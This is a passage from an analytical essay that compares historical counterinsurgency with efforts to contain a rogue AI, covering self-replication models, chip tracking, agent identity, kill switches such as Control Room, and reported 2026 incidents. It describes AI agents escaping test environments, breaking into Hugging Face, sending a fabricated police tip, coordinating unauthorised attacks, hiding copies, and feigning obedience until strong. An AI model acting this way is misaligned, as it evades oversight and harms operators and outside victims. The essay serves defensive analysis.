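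These cases are a good test of whether broad reform is necessary. If governments won without it even in the wars that made reform famous, the usual account is wrong. Magsaysay's tiny land programme supports Hazelton's view. But she draws her theory from victories, which is also the problem with studying only the four campaigns. Many losing governments also made deals with elites and coerced civilians. Diem relied on loyal generals and province chiefs and was still overthrown.

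Her argument is also more persuasive about land reform and democracy than about soldiers' behavior. Huk recruitment collapsed after the army stopped robbing villages, even though tenants got almost no land. RAND found that wars ended sooner when governments made significant reforms, and that peace lasted longer when the reforms covered both the government and the army. Reform may still be partly a sign of a capable government, since weak governments struggle to change anything.

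The evidence supports controlling the flow of supplies much more strongly than it supports punishing civilians. Controlling supplies nearly always requires some coercion, and governments have sometimes won while being extremely cruel. But none of these studies shows that cruelty helped beyond its effect on supplies.

### Does time favour governments?

Connable and Libicki put the median length of an insurgency at ten years and found that governments became slightly more likely to win as a war went on. In the sample of 71 wars, government victories took a median of eleven years and defeats just under eight.

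This does not prove that waiting helps a government. Strong insurgents may win early, so the wars that last may be mostly against weaker ones. The government's chances would then look better in later years even if waiting did not improve them.

The government win rate also depends on which wars are counted. RAND left out 12 wars, including Palestine, Algeria and Rhodesia, where the stronger side gave up or lost power. Including all 12, governments won 29 of 71 wars, or 41 per cent instead of 47. RAND had a reasonable purpose for leaving them out, because it wanted to find which methods work when historical circumstances had not already decided the outcome. But a study of whether insurgents can outlast a stronger enemy needs those wars, because in several of them the insurgents did.

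Good methods also take time to work. After a winning government's good practices clearly outnumbered its bad ones, the war lasted a median of 69 more months, or nearly six years. The average was more than eight years, and the range was very wide. These figures depend somewhat on when a war is considered over. RAND ends the Malayan war in 1955, about five years after Briggs began resettlement, but counting to the end of the Emergency makes it about ten years.

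Governments finished their wars sooner when they cut the insurgents' supplies and controlled their own borders. So a longer war probably helps a government that is doing these things and can sustain them. Where the insurgents can still replace their losses, a longer war may only give the government's supporters more time to tire of it.

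## Whether a hostile AI would resemble an insurgency

A government that controls an insurgency's supplies can usually sustain a long war. The same might be true of humanity in a conflict with a rogue AI, an AI that acts against its operators' instructions and outside their control. The comparison only makes sense if the AI starts weak and gathers strength slowly. An AI far more capable than people from the start might win before anyone could organise a campaign.

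### The case for optimism

An AI needs chips, data centres and electricity to run. It needs money to get more of them, and people to build and repair the machines, at least until robots can do that work. Humans control all of these today. The Malayan guerrillas could plant gardens in the jungle when the villages stopped feeding them, but an AI has no similar way to produce its own chips. It would have to get them from people, who might refuse to supply them or notice if they were stolen.

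The more an AI did, the easier it would be to find. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and open-source investigation about detecting AI systems outside human control. It concludes that the most reliable way to find them is to look at traffic to a small number of cloud providers, because the most capable systems depend on those providers for every step of their reasoning.

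Weak movements also tend to fail. *The Challenges of Next Gen Insurgency*, published by the US Army War College, points out that most insurgencies never take root. Some Cold War experts overlooked these failures and so thought skilled guerrillas were unstoppable.

Britain could withdraw from Palestine and survive, but humanity would have nowhere to withdraw to. People who knew that an AI threatened their survival would have the strongest possible reason to keep fighting, though they would first have to agree that the threat was real.

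*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives this argument some support. It describes a hypothetical struggle between people and superintelligent AIs that might last a long time, because gaining power takes time. The description was a warning, but a long struggle would also give people time to cut off the AIs' supplies.

### Matching the methods

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares an escaped AI to a rogue state such as North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. The AI could steal money to pay for larger projects and keep copies of itself in scattered data centres. In insurgency terms, the money and computing power would be its tangible support, and the data centres would be its sanctuary.

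A hostile AI would most resemble an insurgency in its dependence on supplies. RAND found that supplies mattered more to insurgents than popular approval, and this should be even more true of an AI, which can run on a machine whose owner has never heard of it. A cloud company that rented computers to a customer with a false identity could be giving the AI tangible support without knowing it.

For a hostile AI, a sanctuary would be any machine that nobody monitors. Bollinger and colleagues warn that outsiders can see much less of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) when it runs entirely on local computers instead of in the cloud. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that smaller wars could make a loss of control more harmful, partly because people would find it harder to detect and stop a dangerous system in such wars. It calls this the most speculative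 of its three hypotheses. A government might also shelter a rogue AI because it hoped to use it, much as Sri Lanka's president once armed the Tamil Tigers because he wanted Indian troops to leave.

None of these works compares population control with the control of AI agents, but similar measures could be used on agents. Identity cards and gate searches in Malaya made it harder for a guerrilla to pass as a villager or get rice out of a settlement. The equivalent would be to give every agent an identity that others can check, record who is responsible for it, and limit the systems and compute it can use. Some measures of this kind already exist. People would lose some privacy and convenience, but nobody would have to burn farms or confine families behind fences.

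Intelligence work is harder to transfer. An experienced investigator told Bollinger and colleagues that the analogy with human attackers was "more restrictive than helpful". Human groups have budgets, legal worries and ideologies, which help analysts guess what they want. An escaped AI might have goals that nobody thought to look for. But a captured copy might be more useful than a captured guerrilla, because researchers could test it in thousands of situations and many other copies would probably behave the same way.

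No army has fought a war against a hostile AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls rogue AI a blind spot in defence planning, which traditionally deals with states and human groups.

### Copies instead of recruits

The Boers had to find each new fighter among a small population. A rogue AI could add to its numbers by copying itself, and every copy could then make more. Its growth would be proportional to its size, unlike that of the invented insurgency, which gained a fixed number of recruits each year. Suppose the copies double every month and defenders then remove a share of the total:

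copies next month = 2 × copies now × (1 − share removed)

| Share removed each month | Monthly change | Copies after a year, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Up 20% | About 8,900 |
| 50% | None | 1,000 |
| 60% | Down 20% | About 70 |
| 75% | Down 50% | None |

If an AI doubled its number of copies every month, defenders would have to remove more than half of the copies each month to make the total fall. A small difference in their success rate would determine whether the AI spread or disappeared. Delay would also do far more harm than it did against guerrillas. Food-denial operations in Malaya took months in each district, and in three months an unopposed AI would become eight times as large.

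The monthly doubling is only an assumption. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) models the spread of unauthorised AI agents inside companies and finds a similar threshold, above which growth is exponential. But it says there is no known measurement of how often the things agents create then create more without human involvement. It also says that constraints such as compute budgets would limit growth in a real organisation.

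With a fixed supply of compute, the number of copies would level off instead of growing without end. Suppose the AI can reach only enough machines for 10,000 copies, and copying slows steadily to zero as they fill up. If defenders remove 40 per cent of copies a month, the number levels off at about 3,300. Halving the available compute halves that number. Controlling compute could therefore contain a rogue AI even if defenders were only moderately successful at finding copies. Eliminating it would still require removing more than half each month, because copying slows little while most machines are free.

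Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider what happens when the agents help one another. In their model, a population grows when

κ × p > μ

Here p is the chance that an attempt to add agents succeeds, κ is the average number of new agents a success adds per existing agent, and μ is the share of agents lost in the same period. If the agents work separately, p doesn't depend on how many there are, but if they cooperate, p rises with their numbers. Cooperation therefore creates a critical size, below which a group shrinks and above which it grows.

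In one illustration, a group needs one attempt in five to succeed to break even, but 16 agents working together succeed only one time in ten. A company that tested those 16 would see no sign of growth. Yet if adding members raises the success rate even slightly, a group of more than about 463 would grow.

Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that today's agents are near such a threshold. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. Their model also assumes that compute never runs short and that large groups lose the same share of agents as small ones. If large groups are easier to detect, they will lose a larger share as they grow and may stop growing. The optimistic argument depends on whether, as the AI's numbers grow, detection improves faster than the AI's ability to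 get more machines, which nobody has measured directly.

Removing copies could also make the survivors harder to catch. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies which hide better would gradually replace the others. It also says that shutting down servers would stop working once an AI could copy itself reliably. That claim is too strong, because shutting down a server still removes the copies on it. The result depends on whether defenders can remove copies faster than the AI replaces them.

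### Small enough to hide

In an online debate in 2024, people interested in AI safety disagreed about how dangerous escaped AI agents of roughly human ability would be. One side argued that the more work the agents did, the easier they would be to find and shut down. It also argued that the agents would struggle to keep up with AI companies, which would have far more compute, and that if governments could agree to slow AI development, they could probably agree to restrict rogue agents too.

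The other side replied that eliminating rogue agents completely might be very difficult. Chips that nobody tracks are scattered around the world, and some countries would probably have looser rules than others. One contributor mentioned insurgencies as an example of groups that survive enormous efforts to destroy them. But the contributor did not claim that rogue agents could get even a twentieth of the world's chips, and thought the agents' position might worsen as people took more care over new chips.

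The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to, because an AI could survive without becoming a serious threat. The Malayan communists, for example, survived on the Thai border for 29 years after the Emergency ended but never came close to taking power.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report tests in which language models copied themselves across deliberately insecure machines. They point out that defenders would have to disable every copy.

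A later forum post describes a war game in Washington in which the players shut down servers around the world after an AI went rogue. The shutdown took months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off the other AIs that might have opposed it, and most players thought the hidden AI would find a way to regain power. A war game can only show what its players believe, and these players were imagining an opponent much cleverer than themselves. But the game does point to a weakness in the Malayan comparison, because an AI in hiding might become much more capable over time, which a few men in the jungle could not.

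### Whom time would favour

Rising AI capability could help either side. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, better individual agents lower the critical size, so a group that is too small to grow this year could be large enough next year with the same number of copies.

This assumes that the hidden AI improves along with the rest of the field. If it could only run an old model on a few stolen machines, its opponents' newer systems might soon outperform it. It could avoid this by obtaining newer models or by recruiting AI systems that were already running. Crawley and Tanaka count recruitment as one way for a population to grow. They cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used an internal message board to coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems. Although those agents were pursuing rewards rather than planning a long war, they cooperated without permission.

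Time would favour the defenders if they could keep new models and large amounts of compute away from the rogue AI, and could trust the AI systems working for them. If either condition failed, a long campaign could give the AI time to build up its strength, as ceasefires did for the Tamil Tigers.

An AI might also be better at waiting. The Boers had to think about their hungry families, and many Malayan guerrillas gave up because they had lost hope. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scenario in which an AI rebuilds infrastructure over periods much longer than a human life, but only after it has subdued its opponents. Until then, every month in hiding would carry some risk of discovery.

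### Could the two sides make a deal?

Several of the wars described earlier ended with an agreement, and amnesties shortened others. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a standard theory of bargaining to ask whether people and AIs could also reach an agreement. His most recent citation is from August 2024, so his argument predates the latest agents. It covers only AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks a much stronger AI would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants.

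The theory starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything and the war would destroy 20 per cent of it, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. Both would do better with any division that gave each more than 40 per cent. But if each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 per cent from fighting, and no division can give both sides that much.

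Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common because it is hard to measure what AIs can do, and neither side would have fought such a war before. If people expected the AI to become much stronger, they also could not trust it to keep today's bargain, so they might attack while they still had the advantage. The AI might foresee this and strike first. An off-switch is especially hard to bargain over, because accepting one would weaken the AI.

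He also thinks the two sides would struggle to limit a war. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or civilians, but an AI may have neither, and the data centres it uses may be inside human cities. He thinks guerrilla war is also possible, especially in states with weak institutions.

Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, trade, and political rights for AIs. Granting political rights would resemble the offer of citizenship in Malaya, which gave many Chinese residents something they wanted and could see for themselves. It is much less clear what a rogue AI would want, or how anyone could check that every copy was keeping its side of a deal. The Boer delegates at Vereeniging could tell their commandos to stop fighting, but one copy of an AI might have no such authority over the others. If the copies were all alike, though,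 they might accept the same terms.

The theory is less informative about an AI that never reveals that there is a conflict. An AI that expected people to attack it while it was weak would have good reason to look harmless.

### An AI that waits while it obeys

Briggs could cut off the Malayan guerrillas because he knew they existed and roughly how they got their food. An AI might instead do its assigned work well until it was strong enough to stop obeying. It would not need to steal compute, because its owners would provide it. Defenders would have no separate force to isolate, and the AI's growth would not look suspicious if customers were paying for the extra copies.

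Bollinger and colleagues consider a related case, in which an institution gives an AI agent legitimate access and the agent goes beyond its intended limits. They think this could happen with existing capabilities. Ordinary security tools may not detect it, because the agent has not broken in and uses no malicious software. As the agent proves useful, people check its work less carefully and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. While fixing a routine bug in December 2025, an Amazon coding agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Nothing suggests the agent was hostile, but it caused the outage using access that people had given it.

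The closest historical parallel to a hostile AI is Colonel Pham Ngoc Thao, who helped run South Vietnam's strategic hamlets while secretly working for the communists. The hamlets' fences and guards were no protection against him because he helped decide where they went.

Waiting would be risky for an AI because developers regularly retrain and replace their models, and it might lose its goals or its position if it waited too long. It would also have to hide its intentions in every test. In one forum scenario, an AI escapes early because it is afraid to build a successor that might not share its goals. It would then be short of compute and on the run, much as in the optimistic argument. The risk from a patient AI is therefore greatest if it can influence how developers train its successors, or if people trust it enough to stop checking it.

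Suspicion alone might not justify switching such a system off. Zhukov argues that governments remove whole populations when they cannot tell which civilians support the insurgents. The equivalent would be to shut down every copy of a suspect model, including those doing useful work. That might do little harm while few people relied on it, but the use of agents is growing quickly. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites estimates that a quarter of active projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, already use coding agents. Most of those programmers could presumably manage without them for a while, but a hospital or electricity company that had reorganised its work around one model might not be able to.

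A patient AI might run a government's power stations, which the guerrillas in Malaya never did. With each year of good service, people would depend on it more and suspect it less. If essential services could keep running after losing any one model, a shutdown would be less disruptive, but people would have to arrange this before they had any reason to distrust the model.

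## Cutting a rogue AI off from computing power and hiding places

A rogue AI that can reach fewer machines can run fewer copies, so defenders could try to contain it by tracking chips, checking who rents computers, limiting what AI agents can reach and building ways to stop them. The success of these measures would depend largely on where the AI was running. A company can inspect its own data centres, but an AI that had left them might be running on computers that nobody was watching.

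### Inside the company and outside it

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, considered future AI agents that had escaped, made money and rented their own computers. It found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying on a large scale. METR thought it would be impractical for the authorities to shut them all down if they ran on many hidden clusters of linked computers.

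In May 2026 METR reached a more reassuring conclusion about agents still inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used them. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or protected it against a high-priority effort to remove it.

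These two assessments are compatible. A company owns its machines, keeps records of what runs on them and can switch them off, whereas police would first have to find hidden clusters, possibly in countries that refused to help. The 2024 analysis also concerned agents that might exist one day, while the 2026 assessment covered the models that four companies were using in February and March of that year. The 2026 assessment is therefore not evidence that hidden clusters have become easier to close, and it may go out of date quickly as models improve.

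An AI that copied itself out of a company's data centre would be harder to cut off from computing power than one still inside. To get out, it would have to take its weights, the very large set of numbers that makes up a trained model. Guarding the weights is probably more useful than any search after they are gone.

### Tracking chips

To run the most capable models, a hidden cluster would need specialised chips. Only a few companies design these chips and even fewer can manufacture them, so officials who wanted to track every new chip could start at the factory. The guards at Malaya's village gates had a harder job in this respect, because any family could save a little rice to smuggle out to the insurgents.

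*Superintelligence Strategy*, which compares an escaped AI to a rogue state, proposes that governments control advanced chips somewhat as they control the materials for nuclear weapons. Sellers would need licences and would report sales and resales, so officials would know who had the chips. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Manufacturers would add security features through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. A chip could then report its location, stop working if someone moved it to a forbidden country, or connect only to other chips on an approved list.

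One way to check a chip's location from a distance is to time its replies. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second. If the answer arrives after *t* seconds, the signal has gone there and back, so

distance ≤ 200,000 × *t* ÷ 2 km

A reply that took a hundredth of a second must have come from within about 1,000 km. Timing replies from several places narrows the area further. A slow reply shows much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method can confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be. It can't find a chip that has stopped replying, but inspectors would at least know which owner to visit.

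The United States has adopted parts of this programme and dropped others. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the limits several times. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued licensing rules that covered much of the world, then announced in May that it would withdraw them. That same month, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. In December 2025 Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, said it had built location software that customers could choose to install.

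These measures were all responses to smuggling and to competition with China. They would make it harder for a rogue AI to build up its own stock of new chips, but would do little about old chips that nobody had registered. They also show only where a chip is, so a chip could be in the data centre where it is supposed to be and still be running a rogue AI, if its owner had rented it to the wrong customer.

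### Checking who rents the computers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Officials were thinking mainly of hackers and rival governments, so the proposal left out American customers. It also focused mostly on training, but a rogue AI that already had its weights would only need computers to run on.

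Banks have made similar checks for decades, and criminals still launder money through them. Someone with a genuine passport could rent computers for an AI, perhaps without knowing that the customer was an AI. But the AI would then depend on that person, who might become suspicious and report it. The Malayan guerrillas also risked being reported each time they took on a new supplier.

Cloud companies could also look at how customers use their machines, including the traffic that Bollinger and colleagues thought most revealing. But a hospital or a newspaper may not want its provider to read its files. To intrude less, providers could record only how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves in and out. They could then ask about unusual cases, though many would turn out to be innocent.

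### Knowing which agents are running

Organisations that use AI agents also need to know which ones they have and what each can do. In April 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) and CISA (2026), the American agency responsible for protecting computer networks and infrastructure, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The paper recommends limiting agents' access, managing their identities and monitoring what they do.

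A co-founder of the security company Mitiga describes what this might involve in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Each agent would have its own short-lived login, which the organisation could cancel at any time. The organisation would also keep a list of its agents, with the owner, model and access of each. Systems that agents use would keep their own records of what the agents did, stored where the agents could not alter them, because an agent's own account may be wrong.

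Such an inventory covers only the agents that someone has registered. To find the others, an organisation has to compare the list with what its computers are doing.

Being able to cancel an agent's access is also of little use if nobody has tested it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" before an agent gets access to any system. The organisation orders the agent to stop, then checks that it has lost its access and stopped acting. The drill should include groups of agents working together, because tests of single agents may miss what a group can do.

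India's central bank published draft guidance in June 2026 that calls for the ability to suspend or deactivate an AI model, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper also cites reports that several American banks are restricting their AI agents' access and reviewing how to stop them.

### Isolating data centres

An agent without internet access cannot rent an outside server or send its weights to one. A company can disconnect the machines it uses to train and test models from the internet, or let them reach only a short list of approved addresses through a monitored gateway. It can also build fresh virtual machines for each job and delete them afterwards, which leaves fewer places for an unwanted program to remain.

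Isolation is simple in principle, but people have to set it up correctly. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models affected outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the company's testing partner.

OpenAI cut its models off from the internet when it resumed training on 1 October after a pause, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This is practical for training, but many customers pay for agents because the agents can search the web, send messages and change files, so a company can only limit those agents' access.

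In a September 2025 speech reported in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said that most safety work was done in software, on the assumption that the hardware would work as it should. He called for emergency stops in the hardware of AI clusters and sensors to detect abnormal behaviour. Hardware controls might keep working after an agent had gained control of the software, but engineers would have to design them into the machines from the start.

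### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The break-in was an unplanned test of how quickly companies could detect and remove rogue agents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
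| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced new security rules |

OpenAI took eight days from the start of the intrusion to notice that something was wrong, and only about one more to begin containing it. By then the victim had already made the attack public. OpenAI's speed once it noticed fits METR's judgement two months earlier that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, but a company has to suspect something before it investigates.

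Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for certain jobs, including those that could execute code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the rules OpenAI announced in August included stricter security standards for training and more monitoring. OpenAI also said it was working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down by unplugging a single machine.

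Other incidents took even longer to come to light. Mitiga's co-founder writes in TechRadar that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that nobody noticed for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach there 84 days after it happened. Delays that long would matter far more if the agents were multiplying, which these were not.

### Stopping a model's output

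The time it takes to stop an agent has three parts:

total time = time to detect the problem + time to decide + time to carry out the decision

In September, OpenAI's monitoring system detected that a research model had got past the limits on its internet access, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

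On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can cut a job off from the models it uses. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identity number. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks the number with Control Room and refuses the request if a researcher or a monitoring system has cancelled the job. OpenAI therefore does not have to rely on the job's own software to obey an order to stop.

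According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the model's output ends at most 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. The system stores permissions for a short time to avoid a full check on every request, so a cancelled job can continue until its stored permission runs out. OpenAI hopes to reduce the delay to zero, but 35 seconds is only about 0.4 per cent of the time it took to stop the September run. Faster detection and decisions would now save much more time than removing this delay.

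Control Room should also help with decisions, because a monitoring model can order a shutdown without waiting for a person. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. This rule first applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. It also searches continually for models running outside the system.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many alarms were false. False alarms matter because researchers who keep losing work to them may press for a less sensitive monitor. CIOL also says that the rest of a job's software may keep running after the model's output stops.

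Control Room covers OpenAI's research computers, and the company has separate ways to shut down the models it offers to customers. Neither would stop a copy whose weights had left the company, because it would run on someone else's inference engine. Control Room therefore strengthens METR's 2026 conclusion but does little to change its 2024 one.

### The American guide to incidents

On 16 October 2026, the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies call AI "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directed them to.

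National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets out the guide's definition of a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, and those actions compromise the operator's limits or its ability to oversee the agents. The AI is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The definition excludes an agent that an attacker has tricked or tampered with, because the agencies count its actions as instructed. That makes sense for classifying a finished case, but during an emergency responders may not know whether an attacker is involved, and they have to stop the agent either way.

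The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Companies should expect agents to find mistakes in company security, and should give agents only the access they need. Companies should pay particular attention to ways someone could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring. For detection, the agencies suggest planting "canaries", decoys that set off an alarm if an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't.

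The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the later stages. A company should decide in advance when to shut agents down, including when its monitors stop working or someone tampers with them. It should keep the weights and the test environment as evidence, and check that the monitors, records, network limits and shutdown controls work before it restarts the agents. The agencies also ask companies to report incidents and near misses to the government, and to tell the public as soon as feasible.

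Much of this addresses failures that had already happened. Clear rules for shutting down a run, for instance, might have prevented the confusion at OpenAI in September. But the guide is voluntary and written mainly for the companies that build and test these agents. Mitiga's co-founder objects that it was not written for outside victims, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents the leading companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The co-founder also thinks it should have covered the logins and permissions through which agents act. Mitiga is a security company with an interest in selling such protection, but Hugging Face did need to detect agents it had never agreed to host.

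NIST plans further guidance on AI incident response after a workshop with more than 400 people. Some participants warned that AI agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If they are right, companies will have to automate more shutdowns and accept that some will interrupt harmless work.

### Last resorts

If all of these measures failed, copies of a dangerous AI might be running on computers around the world. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three options a government might still try, each of which it could, in principle, carry out alone and at short notice. He concludes that none of them is reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

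The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The explosions would produce electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that can damage electronics and power grids. *How to kill a rogue AI*, a Vox article, describes a 1962 test called Starfish Prime, in which the United States exploded a 1.45-megaton bomb about 400 km above the Pacific. The pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 km away.

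The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion reaches only places within line of sight of the blast. An explosion about 400 km up would affect a circle about 2,200 km in radius, or 3 per cent of the Earth's surface. Covering the whole planet would take at least 34 explosions, and more in practice because the circles would have to overlap. The effect would also be uneven, and shielded or underground computers might survive it, while hospitals, water pumps and telephones mostly lack such shielding. Another nuclear power might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

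The second option is to shut down the internet everywhere, which would stop copies of the AI from communicating or spreading through it. But the internet has no central switch, and its networks are designed to reroute data when a connection fails. Undersea cables carry 97 per cent of its international traffic, but there are too many cables and alternatives for cutting them to work worldwide. A successful shutdown would do enormous economic damage and make it harder for the defenders to coordinate. It would not stop copies already running on local machines, which could spread again once people restored the connections. The shutdown would therefore have to last until the defenders had found nearly all of those copies.

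The third option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. Vermeer considers simple programs that would spread through networks and compete with it for computing power, and more capable ones that would hunt it down. This would do far less physical damage than a nuclear explosion, and hunting programs could search many machines at once. But a program strong enough to take computers away from a capable AI might itself be hard to control, and people might then have to remove it as well. Developers would also need to build and test it before the emergency, without having seen the AI it was meant to defeat.

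Like the burning of the Boer farms, the first two options deprive an enemy of resources by destroying things ordinary people need. The Boers needed those farms at least as much as the British did, whereas people may depend on electricity and the internet more than a hidden AI with its own generator would. A coordinated closure of the world's large data centres would do much less harm than either option, but many governments and companies would have to agree to it.

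## Whether governments and companies would act in time and persist

A worldwide shutdown would work only if governments and companies agreed to it quickly and kept to it. RAND has used a role-playing exercise to explore how American officials might handle such a crisis. Companies and governments responded to the real incidents of 2026 within days or weeks, but most of their measures were brief, voluntary or both.

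### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation.

Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former principals, meaning officials senior enough to sit on such a committee, and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All eleven players in the fourth run came from government, compared with one of the twelve in the third.

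The exercise begins after a cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players must advise the president, and their options include military action against a foreign state and a shutdown of digital systems.

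In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess could have ruined the right response. Waiting for proof was risky too, and players said fear of another attack would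 push them towards more aggressive action.

Attribution was faster in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents within four days of the victim's announcement, but it could search its own records. If an operator had not noticed that its agents were missing, or did not want to admit it, governments would be in much the same position as RAND's players.

The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They wanted to protect critical infrastructure and military communications better, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and driverless cars. None of these steps would have committed the United States to a confrontation with China, so officials could have started them during the investigation.

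All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, and they had no list of the infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The government would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, many of them possibly abroad. Some players wanted physical off-switches built into the machines.

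Players in two of the runs discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

An exercise like this is good at finding gaps in a plan. Four groups with very different members asked for much of the same missing information, so the concern was probably not limited to one group. But the players' low opinion of American shutdown capability was a judgement that nobody tested by trying to shut anything down. The researchers also chose a scenario in which the agents had already spread worldwide, so the results don't show how likely that is or whether officials would have caught the agents earlier. They show even less about persistence, because the story covers only two meetings a week apart, and no player had to defend months of closed networks to voters.

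### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face intrusion and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

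OpenAI tightened its security during the pause and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). But smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers went ahead, Fortune reported.

The September pause was shorter but covered more. It began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It then had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems,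 and resumed training on 1 October.

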